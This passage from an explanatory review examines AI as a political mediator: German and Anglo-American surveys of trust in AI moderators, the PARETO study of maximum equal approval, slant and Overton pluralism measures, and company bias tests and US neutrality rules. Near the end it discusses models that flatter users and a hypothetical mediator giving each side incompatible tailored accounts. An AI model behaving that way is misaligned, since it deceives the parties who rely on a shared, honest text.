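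| Spokesman | Statements in an absent group's name | AI representing its members | Hata and colleagues: 17 listeners, three people represented |
| Adviser | A judgement on what to do | AI arguing against its preferred option | Cheng and colleagues: 12 people, who only imagined it |

There is less evidence about the more intrusive roles, so an AI coach seems the safest choice for a first attempt between two hostile communities. Each side could also use a model it trusted, without having to agree on one with the other side. The drawback is that one side might have a much better coach.

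A less intrusive use of AI can be at least as objectionable as a more intrusive one. Everyone in the Afghan groups could see the facilitator and judge its questions, whereas someone who receives a conciliatory message may not know that a machine wrote it, and could feel cheated on finding out.

### Can a detached adviser break a deadlock?

Cheng and colleagues argue that people see an AI mediator as neutral because it has no stake in the outcome, but that for the same reason they may not listen when it tells them what to do.

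The 12 students worked in groups of three on a scripted dispute about how a project team should divide ten points among technical repairs, the business pitch and user research. Each group member had instructions to favour a different item. When an AI system called Spritz detected tension, it paused the group chat, questioned each member in private and posted an anonymous summary of their views. After 15 minutes, the students discussed what such a system should and should not do.

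Participants mostly liked Spritz as a neutral "listener" or "secretary". Several wanted a future version to give advice, but they doubted that the advice would have much influence. One said that AI cannot take responsibility for what it says and so should not count as a team member. Another predicted that deadlocked teammates would dismiss its judgement as "not understanding the situation". These doubts resemble the case for the insider-partial mediator, who has to live with the result.

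However, the student who predicted the dismissal also thought people might concede more readily if the AI, rather than a teammate, asked them to. Giving way to a machine may feel less like losing to a rival, so the AI's detachment could help break a deadlock. The argument about responsibility would also apply to consultants, who, as the student who made it observed, are not responsible for the team's decision either. Yet people do listen to consultants, so expertise and a reputation to protect may matter more than sharing the consequences.

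The claim is plausible but untested. Spritz summarised but made no recommendations, the disagreement was scripted, and the researchers analysed what students said in the workshop, not how they had behaved in the dispute. A proper test would give deadlocked groups the same recommendation, attribute it at random to an AI system, an outside consultant or a colleague, and count how many groups accepted it from each source.

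## Would people take part? A German survey on deliberation run by AI

Everyone in the experiments described so far had already agreed to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked Germans whether they would want to join an online political discussion, and varied whether AI or people would do some of the work.

### Identical tasks, done by AI or by people

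In February 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,850 adults, using quotas to match the German population on age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read short descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from a list of 12. In three of the descriptions "AI tools" did the task, and in the other three "human moderators" did. The descriptions were otherwise almost identical.

After each description, respondents rated their interest in joining such a session from one to seven. They also rated five statements about its quality, such as whether the discussion would be fair and whether they trusted the process. These are the shares above the midpoint of each scale:

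| | Done by people | Done by AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% | −7.4 points |
| Expect good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% | −9.4 points |

This AI penalty means that for every 100 people willing to join when humans did the task, about 84 were willing when AI did it. On the seven-point scales, the average with AI was 0.30 points lower for willingness (about 0.15 standard deviations) and 0.29 points lower for quality (about 0.23 standard deviations). These effects are modest, but the sample was large enough to make them statistically clear.

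Respondents were most hesitant about AI processing information and arguments. This covered summarising contributions, highlighting key arguments, mapping arguments to find areas of agreement, and combining people's opinions. For fact-checking, they rated AI about the same as humans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find this surprising, because experts tend to think AI is better suited to summarising than to checking facts. Perhaps people worry more about a machine deciding what they meant than about one checking a claim. Their hesitancy is awkward for AI mediation, because the Habermas Machine mostly summarises and combines opinions.

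The researchers asked people who had shown little or no interest in an AI-run session to explain why. Of these 761 respondents, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. Some of the 761 would presumably have turned down a human-run session too.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch mention corporate and often foreign control of AI as a possible source of distrust. But the descriptions in their experiment did not name a developer, so it cannot show whether naming an American or German company would have changed the answers.

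### Who is put off

The size of the penalty depended on what people thought of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch estimated how much a person's willingness changes when AI replaces people. Leaving out two terms that were close to zero, their model is

Δ = −0.296 + 0.074(*B* − 3.76) − 0.125(*R* − 4.58) + 0.035(*E* − 2.72) + 0.100(*H* − 3.18)

Each letter is a score from one to seven, and the number subtracted from it is the average in the sample:

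- *B* is how much the person thinks AI benefits society.
- *R* is how risky they think it is.
- *E* is how often they use it.
- *H* is how far they think AI could develop human traits, such as a sense of humour or morals.

For someone with average scores, the change is −0.30. For someone two points more worried about the risks and two points less convinced of the benefits, it is −0.69. For someone with the opposite views, it is +0.10, a slight preference for AI. The two omitted terms measured attitudes to technology in general, so people can like what technology does for their daily lives and still be put off by an AI moderator.

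The survey does not show that giving a mediator a name and a personality would increase its perceived legitimacy, because people who already attribute human traits to AI may differ in other ways. Developers might still be tempted to try this because of the result for human traits, but any increase in perceived legitimacy would not make the mediator more trustworthy.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch infer that AI could create a new "deliberative divide", in which people's attitudes to AI affect who takes part in public discussion. Such discussions already tend to attract people who are interested in politics and enjoy thinking hard, and both traits also predicted willingness to take part in this survey. The researchers say that the new divide cuts across older ones, such as education. This is less certain than the penalty itself, because they say they do not know how attitudes to AI are distributed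 across society. If distrust of AI were concentrated in one class or region, the new divide would reinforce an old one.

In the full results, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing than others to join a discussion run by humans, other things being equal. This difference roughly disappeared when AI ran the discussion. An AI moderator may therefore put off people who would otherwise have taken part.

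### What an approval rate can hide

Suppose a town invites 1,000 people to discuss a plan. Of these, 600 are comfortable with AI and 400 distrust it, and the two groups also disagree about the plan. Half of each group attends if people run the discussion, but only 50 of the 400 distrustful people attend if AI runs it.

| | Comfortable with AI | Distrust AI | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
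| Would approve the final statement | 540 (90%) | 80 (20%) | 620 (62%) |
| Attend if people run it | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Approve | 270 | 40 | 310 (62%) |
| Attend if AI runs it | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Approve | 270 | 10 | 280 (80%) |

The same statement gets 62% approval in one case and 80% in the other. The 80% is accurate for the people who came, but it does not represent the 350 distrustful people who stayed at home. They could reasonably complain that the choice of mediator had kept them out.

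The approval rate is misleading here only because people who distrust AI are also more likely to oppose the plan. If both groups liked the plan equally, the rate would be accurate, although the absent people would still have had no say. The drop in attendance in this invented example is also much steeper than the German results suggest. If 160 distrustful people came, approval would be 66%, which is close to the true rate.

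A large error therefore requires strong distrust on one side of the dispute, which is easy to imagine between hostile communities, for example if one thinks the software belongs to the other. Organisers could detect the problem from max-min agreement only if they compared the right groups. Here max-min agreement would be 20%, but organisers who compared only men with women could miss the problem. They could ask about attitudes to AI during recruitment and offer a human-run session to people who would otherwise refuse.

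### The same message with a different label

In *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, Mirta Galesic, Joshua Becker and a colleague ran the kind of labelling test that Sætra had called for. They used language models to write heated online arguments, each followed by a facilitator's message. They told some participants that the facilitator was an AI and others, who saw the same words, that it was human.

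Participants rated an AI facilitator lower than a human one on competence as well as warmth. The researchers suggest that people doubt AI's social judgement in emotional situations. This doubt is the opposite of the uncritical trust that Sætra feared.

Participants who had seen the AI facilitator were substantially less averse to it than those who had not, though they had only read its messages in an argument between other people. The project summary does not give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so the results are hard to compare with the German ones. A second experiment, in which an AI facilitator joins live conversations between people who disagree, is still under way.

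A facilitator can still be useful when it is labelled as an AI. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, who held ten-minute discussions in small groups. A bot suggested arguments for the group to consider, and the range of arguments widened even when participants knew that it was an AI. People can apparently use a machine's suggestions whether or not they approve of its role.

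### Political outreach in the United States and Britain

A later experiment, reported in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), found an AI penalty on almost every measure except willingness to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,800 people in each country in February and March 2026. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The descriptions varied in whether participants would talk to a human or an AI chatbot, and in whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade.

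| Effect of using AI, in points on a seven-point scale | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

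Willingness did not fall, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest this is because few people wanted to talk to an opposing campaign in the first place. Their explanation is only partly convincing, because average willingness was 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain, not far below the 3.95 in the German survey. In Britain, it also fell by 0.23 when the campaign's aim was to persuade, so it had some room to fall.

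These results are about campaigning, not mediation, but they suggest a risk for organisations that mediate. People may agree to talk to a chatbot and still think less of whoever deployed it. This could seriously harm a peacebuilding network that depends on its reputation, and the harm would not show up in attendance figures.

Americans with colder feelings toward their political opponents, whom a mediator would particularly need to reach, also reacted more negatively to the use of AI on four of the six measures. But Britons who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to AI when asked if they would take part. Neither pattern was statistically significant in the other country. Still, AI might attract some people while putting off others, much as some of the Japanese students felt safer with a chatbot than they would have with real Chinese students.

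### People who used an automated moderator

Participants in real discussions have been much more positive. Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform hosts video discussions without a human moderator. The software queues speakers, limits how long each can talk, prompts quiet members and guides the group through an agenda. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) compared a Japanese event on the platform with an earlier face-to-face event on a very similar topic. Participants were about as satisfied with the automated version as others had been with human moderators. But the two events had different participants and took place at different times, so this is fairly weak evidence that the type of moderator made no difference.

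American participants gave similar ratings. In 2021, 962 people used the platform to discuss climate and energy policy. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, users have rated the platform at least as highly as projects with human moderators.

A Finnish experiment provides a stronger test because it assigned people to moderators at random. *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Citizens' Parliament" that debated drug policy and fuel taxes in November 2023. Its organisers drew lots to place 237 people in online groups on the Stanford platform, 234 in online groups with human moderators and 200 in face-to-face groups. In *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, Lovio reported Grönlund as saying that the setting did not seem to make a significant difference to participants'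 experience. Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode* that opinions also moved in the same direction and became less polarised in all three settings.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that people lose their distrust once they have tried an AI moderator. The facilitator experiment supports this, as do the generally favourable reports from people who had used the Habermas Machine. Using AI for other purposes seems to help less. In the German model, an otherwise average person who uses AI "very often" is still 0.15 points less willing to take part when AI runs the deliberation, and experience with AI made no detectable difference to the quality people expected. But trying an AI moderator can reassure only those who agree to take part.

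Self-selection probably matters too. The Finnish organisers invited 30,000 people, and 2,333 (about 8%) volunteered. Because the lottery came afterwards, self-selection is unlikely to explain why the automated groups did as well as the others. But everyone in all three settings was willing to spend a weekend discussing policy for €200. Their satisfaction is weak evidence about the 92% who did not volunteer, some of whom may have shared the Germans' doubts.

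The German survey also asked about imaginary discussions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that trying AI might make people more supportive, but argue that their questions were realistic, since people deciding whether to accept an invitation usually have only a description to go on. This is a good defence of the survey as a measure of first impressions, but a weaker one of it as a forecast of attendance, because expressing interest doesn't commit anyone to attending. Income and education had no significant effect on stated willingness, although poorer and less educated people are usually less likely to attend. The researchers suggest that money and time may matter more when people have to give up a weekend.

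The design of the survey may also have exaggerated the drop in willingness. Each German respondent read about both AI and human moderators, which invited a comparison. In the outreach experiment, each person read about only one or the other, as they would in a real invitation, and average willingness did not fall. The two studies also differed in country and subject, so survey design may not fully explain the different results. The German data are public, so researchers could check this by comparing responses to only the first description each person saw.

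The AI's role also differs. Germans were most hesitant about software that summarises and combines opinions, whereas the Stanford platform mostly manages the conversation. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain that they deliberately avoided summaries and any expression of opinion. The software suggests neglected arguments to quiet participants, but people have vetted these arguments beforehand. The group votes on whether to move to the next topic. High ratings for this system do not show that the same people would let AI write a joint statement for them.

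Some users may not have known that the moderator was automated. In Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*, a reporter describes a nurse who assumed the platform's voice belonged to Alice Siu, one of the event's organisers. His approval of the moderator would be very weak evidence that he accepted an AI in the role.

In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe an experiment with about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026 that uses AI for tasks closer to those the German respondents disliked. It varies whether AI helps participants learn about the topic and whether it helps combine their views. The experiment can show how participants react to more ambitious uses of AI, but not who would have declined to take part.

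To find out whether people would take part, organisers could send real invitations to a random sample of the public and count who comes. They would tell half that AI will summarise the discussion and half that people will. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also suggest observing whether people accept a real invitation. In a divided society, organisers would have to count each community separately, because a good overall turnout could hide one community's refusal to take part.

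## Can both sides call the same answer fair? The PARETO study of 20 American disputes

The German survey on deliberation described the same task twice and changed only who did it. In a study published in May 2026, Stray and colleagues instead varied the text and told every participant that an AI had written it, without revealing which AI. The study produced PARETO, a collection of Americans' ratings of AI answers to questions about 20 political disputes, including abortion, gun control and deportation.

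An AI mediator between these people would need to write something both sides could accept, and PARETO gives some idea of whether such a text exists. The study did not test mediation itself, since participants read single answers on their own and opponents never had to agree on a text.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, explains why a neutral AI may still change people's political views. If one side has better arguments, they ought to persuade people. A developer could measure people's voting intentions before and after they talked to a model, and adjust the model until the difference disappeared, but the model would then withhold any fact or argument good enough to change someone's mind.

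Stray applies this to an experiment from early 2024, in which conversations with several language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. Stray thinks the shift alone does not prove bias, because it matters whether good or misleading arguments produced it.

Stray proposed asking the two sides instead. Under this approach, an answer is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side think it fairly includes their view, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray called this maximum equal approval and compared it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

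The 2026 paper turns the idea into a formula. Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval scores that the two sides give to answer *y* when the question is *x*. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer *ŷ* is the one on the frontier with the least imbalance:

*ŷ* = arg min { *f*(*s*₁(*x*, *y*), *s*₂(*x*, *y*)) : *y* ∈ *P*(*x*) }

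Here *f* measures imbalance, and "arg min" means the answer that makes *f* as small as possible. Stray and colleagues mainly used the simple difference, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

Four of the tested answers show how the two steps work. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over all 20 issues. A "default" answer is one a model wrote without being told which view to take.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier? |
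|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (written by GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |
| Conservative (written by GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |

Both sides rated the balanced answer 0.08 higher than Grok's, though the two answers are equally even and would count as equally neutral on a test of evenness alone. Choosing Grok's answer would leave both sides less satisfied with no gain in fairness, so the definition excludes it before comparing the gaps. The other three answers remain because switching between any two of them would leave one side less satisfied. Of these, the balanced answer has the smallest gap, so the definition selects it.

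A refusal to answer could fail in the same way as Grok's answer, by treating both sides identically and satisfying neither.

Other measures of imbalance are possible, such as the ratio of the two scores or the max-min rule from the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues. In theory, they all lead to the same answer. Along the frontier, one side's approval falls as the other's rises, so the frontier can cross the line of equal approval only once, and any step away from that crossing leaves one side less satisfied. This assumes that small changes of wording can shift approval by small amounts. With only eight answers to each question, the measures could have given different results, but the balanced answer came first equally often under all three.

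### How the study worked

Stray and colleagues sorted people by their position on each issue, not by party. For abortion, they asked whether it should be legal or illegal in all or most cases. This was sensible because most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers across their four issues. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main left-right divide.

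The questions for the AI models came from Reddit posts and were lightly edited. Each issue had ten questions, ranging from neutral to angry on either side. One of the milder charged questions was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Five models answered every question in about 150 words: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick.

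GPT 5.4 wrote three more answers to each question, one arguing for each side and one balanced. It made the balanced answer by shortening the two one-sided answers to a paragraph each, of equal length, and adding a brief opening and a closing that took no side. Each side's paragraph came first half the time.

Each of the study's 7,434 participants read four answers and rated each one on seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", where "strongly disagree" counts as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5 and "strongly agree" as 1.

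Conservatives were harder to recruit than liberals, so the researchers raised conservatives' pay from $2.25 to $3.00 to get enough participants. The difficulty may have arisen because the recruitment platform has fewer conservatives. But if conservatives who distrust AI stayed away, the scores overstate how acceptable AI is to conservatives.

#### The raters did not know who made the AI

Participants knew that they were judging an AI's answer, but not which model had written it or what instructions it had received. PARETO therefore tested the text apart from its maker's reputation. A conservative who thinks OpenAI is hostile to conservatives could not mark its answers down for that reason, and people's opinions of Elon Musk, whose company built Grok, cannot explain Grok's low scores.

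Stray and colleagues found that people who approved of an answer also tended to agree that "I can trust this AI", and concluded that maximum equal approval produces trust on all sides. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the same person gave both ratings within a minute or two, about an AI with no name. In ordinary use people see the AI's name, and the study cannot show how much of the approval would remain if the parties learned who had built their mediator.

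### What the two sides approved of

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 on both sides for school vouchers and for whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, but abortion and healthcare were harder. The balanced answer achieved maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. The default answers from GPT and Gemini came next, with three each.

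Stray and colleagues describe these as high rates of approval, which is generous, since "agree" counts as 0.75 and a score of 0.60 is closer to indifference than to agreement. The same average can also result from very different reactions. A community would score 0.60 if 80% agreed and 20% strongly disagreed, or if 40% agreed and everyone else had no opinion. A mediator would much prefer the second case, because the first includes a sizeable minority who might fight the text.

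Reactions to the balanced answers look more like mild approval than a split. Participants' ratings, averaged over all seven statements, were 0.75 or higher in 42% of cases and 0.25 or lower in only 4%.

#### The price of balance

People rated answers that argued for their own side higher than balanced ones. On average, conservatives gave their side's answers 0.74 and the balanced answers 0.68, while liberals gave 0.75 and 0.69. Each group rated the balanced answers less than 10% lower, which suggests that a balanced AI would not lose most of its users to a partisan competitor.

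On some issues, approval fell by more than the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Because each side always got one paragraph, Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. That may well be the main reason, but one side's paragraph can still be argued better than the other's. If GPT made a poor case against abortion, conservatives had good reason to rate the balanced answer lower.

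Partisans found an answer that argued for their own side about as fair as a balanced one. On average, they agreed that "This AI response is fair" at most 2% less often when the answer was balanced. A mediator who hears from one community that a draft is fair therefore learns very little about whether it is balanced, and needs to ask the other community too.

#### Which way the models lean

Liberals liked the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did. The gap was largest for GPT, at 0.12, and smallest for Claude, which scored 0.64 with conservatives and 0.70 with liberals. On school vouchers and hate speech, though, most of the models did better with conservatives.

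Grok's average gap over the 20 issues is small partly because its liberal and conservative leans cancel out. Its answers leaned liberal on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and conservative on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Two groups who came to discuss deportation would still get an answer that leaned conservative.

All the models did worse when the question was politically or emotionally charged. This matters for mediation because people in a bitter dispute rarely phrase their questions neutrally.

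### What people disliked

Participants also explained in writing what they liked and disliked. The researchers used language models to sort these comments, and counted the complaints about answers that scored 0.25 or less:

| Complaint | Disliked default answers | Disliked balanced answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 49% | 45% |
| Oversimplified | 43% | 45% |
| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 20% |
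| General distrust of AI | 13% | 16% |
| False balance | 6% | 10% |

False balance means presenting two positions as equally reasonable when the evidence or the potential harm is lopsided. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Only 4% of ratings of balanced answers showed strong dislike, and roughly 0.4% combined it with a complaint of false balance. But Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. An answer that gave a paragraph to each side of the second question would presumably annoy many more people.

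Nearly half of the readers who strongly disliked a balanced answer thought it was one-sided, although it gave both sides the same space. This was the most common complaint, and it looks like the hostile media effect in a small minority of readers.

### Other ways to measure neutrality

#### Perceived slant

In a 2025 study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured whether people think an answer favours one party. The study is the source of the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of unlabelled answers from 24 models and collected 180,126 judgements on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward the Democrats. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning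 on 18 of the 30 questions.

Participants judged Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. PARETO, which tested newer models, also found the largest liberal lean in GPT. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans, so some of the problem seems easy to fix.

Agreement between the parties is valuable because nobody can dismiss it as one side's grievance. However, a model can score perfectly by writing something so empty that it favours nobody. Westwood and colleagues also divide people by party, which suits American elections better than it suits, say, a dispute over labour unions.

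#### The range of views covered

A third approach is to count how many viewpoints an answer represents. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced the term "Overton pluralism" for an AI that gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of choosing one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a number. They asked 1,208 Americans to write down their opinions, vote on other people's, and rate how well answers from eight models represented their own view. A program then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average. For a set of *n* questions, the score is

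OvertonScore = (1/*n*) × Σ (viewpoints covered / viewpoints found)

On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. Suppose an answer represents only the people who want stricter laws (61% of participants) and a group who want some regulation but also affirm gun rights (5%). It covers two of the six viewpoints, so it scores 0.33. If each viewpoint is weighted by its share of participants, the answer scores 0.66.

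The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. Taking the best of the eight models for each viewpoint would raise the score to only 0.69. The researchers also compared seven of the models with the slant study and found that those covering more views tended to seem *more* slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With seven models, this could easily be chance. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that a bland centrist answer may seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

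Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore never falls when an answer adds another viewpoint, even though readers may dislike the addition or tire of the length. Their own method can miss viewpoints because it counts only two sides. When they put the same gun control question to participants, the mixed group had to choose one side. If a peace process recognised only two of six sides, this method would produce an answer that those two approved of equally, without measuring whether the other four approved.

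Stray and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about who counts as a side. They suggest finding sides from the distribution of opinion, with a rule that guarantees representation to any group that is large and like-minded enough. For example, if there are 1,000 people and room for four positions, any such group of 250 would qualify. The rule protects groups in proportion to their numbers, so a small community with a lot at stake could still go unrepresented.

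#### The companies' own tests

AI companies also test their models for political bias, mostly using other models as judges. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five political angles. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (least biased) to 1 (most biased) for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing personal opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal questions produced the most bias.

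OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias. That figure covers all answers, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of opposing requests, such as one for an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for an argument for Republican healthcare policy. A model scores well if it puts the same effort into both. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

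Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the models grade consistently, but they could share a blind spot, and each could also make its own mistakes. For example, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not engage with the request.

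These tests are cheap enough for companies to repeat with every new model. Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions so that others can check the results, and acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. But the main scores in both tests come from a model applying its developer's rules, not from people on each side of an issue. OpenAI reported less bias in GPT-5, and a few months later its successor GPT 5.4 had the widest approval gap in PARETO. These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. Of the two, rival communities would notice the approval gap.

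### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not restrict private use.

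The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. Some of its complaints are about accuracy, such as the complaint that an AI image generator changed the race of the Founding Fathers, and people on both sides could accept those. But whether employers should promote DEI is one of the 20 disputes in PARETO. An answer that called one side's position a dogma would probably lose that side's approval, so it would not be neutral in the sense Stray and colleagues propose.

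The order also didn't explain how to measure neutrality, as Hall complained in *AI's Political Architecture*. That December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo by White House budget director Vought (2025), gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must put the two principles into new contracts and obtain basic documents about each model. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, but the memo sets no test or passing score. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

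The General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a standard contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a revised draft in June kept the principles but dropped the reference to DEI. The revised draft also required the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before charging it for a terminated contract.

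*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections to the revised clause, including to its neutrality principles. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its allies warned that if the government can judge an undefined standard by its own benchmarks, it could press developers to suit the politics of the administration in power. The final clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

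One party to a dispute may see a mediator's compliance with a government neutrality standard as a sign of bias. If a Republican administration certified a model as neutral, that might reassure some conservatives and alarm some liberals, and people in other countries could reasonably wonder whose definition of neutrality was used. No experiment described here has tested these reactions.

### Is neutrality possible at all?

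In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that the neutrality people try to measure cannot exist. Their philosophical argument is that a moderate view is still a view, saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, and people disagree about what would count as neutral. Their technical argument is that models learn from data and human ratings that already contain biases. Even a model that was neutral on average would give some biased answers, because its output is partly random.

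They do not conclude that developers should give up. Borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, they describe eight ways to approximate it:

| Applies to | Technique | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all the reasonable views |
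| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling the answer's bias |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Giving similar answers whoever is asking |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user with a model that shares their leaning |
| One system | System transparency | Disclosing the model's general bias |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Keeping a variety of models with different leanings |

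Refusal is safe and clear but unhelpful, and it is biased if a model refuses one side's questions more often than the other's. Reasonable pluralism gives people the most information, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answers can be long or falsely balanced.

Several of these approaches would be of little use to a mediator. Refusing to discuss the dispute would prevent it from mediating at all. Reflective neutrality would give each side a model it found agreeable, much like Kydd's biased messengers, but would not produce a single text for both to sign. That mainly leaves reasonable pluralism, combined with openness about bias.

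Fisher and colleagues disagree with Stray and colleagues less than their titles suggest, since both accept that no answer is neutral from every point of view. The PARETO researchers respond by defining a neutral answer as one that is equally acceptable to the particular sides in a dispute. This definition can be tested, but someone must first make the contested choices of which sides to include and how to word the question that divides them. Their neutrality is therefore an approximation too, though probably the most useful one for mediation, because mediators need the parties' consent more than a philosophically neutral standpoint.

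Equal approval, like silence, can favour the stronger side, because treating unequal parties equally can preserve the inequality. Stray and colleagues reply that the weaker side is often the smaller one, and equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one. They add that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other away, and that the parties often disagree about which of them is weaker. Many Israelis and Palestinians would recognise that disagreement. But equal approval of a text does not equalise power over what happens afterwards, and the researchers accept that one side's approval should sometimes count for more.

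### Can approval reward flattery or error?

People may approve of an answer because it is pleasant rather than true, and language models are known to flatter. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover a narrower range of views once users reveal their own beliefs. A mediator that adjusted its summary to each reader in this way could win high approval from both sides while giving them incompatible accounts.

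Maximum equal approval keeps an answer from succeeding by flattering only one side, because both sides judge the same text. The conservative answer in PARETO pleased conservatives, but its score of 0.48 among liberals ruled it out. Flattery aimed at both sides is harder to rule out. An answer that praised both for their thoughtful concerns might gain a little approval from each, and the formula would not penalize it.

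Stray and colleagues make a similar argument about errors. They expect people to object to weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other, so a false claim would lose an answer more approval than it gained. They cite research suggesting that partisan motives can help crowds of volunteers check facts. They also argue that most political controversies involve values as well as facts, including values about which sources to believe. They therefore hope that answers with maximum equal approval will tend to be accurate, but they leave this for future research. PARETO did not test whether the highest-scoring answers were true.

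The mechanism also depends on somebody spotting the mistake. A false statistic about immigration that helps one side will probably annoy the other, who may know the correct figure. But neither side will challenge an error that both believe. If two communities share a river and both think it carries twice as much water as it does, a proposal to divide the supposed amount equally could win high and equal approval. Only somebody who had measured the river would have a reason to object.

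## Conversations that change beliefs: conspiracy theories and election fraud

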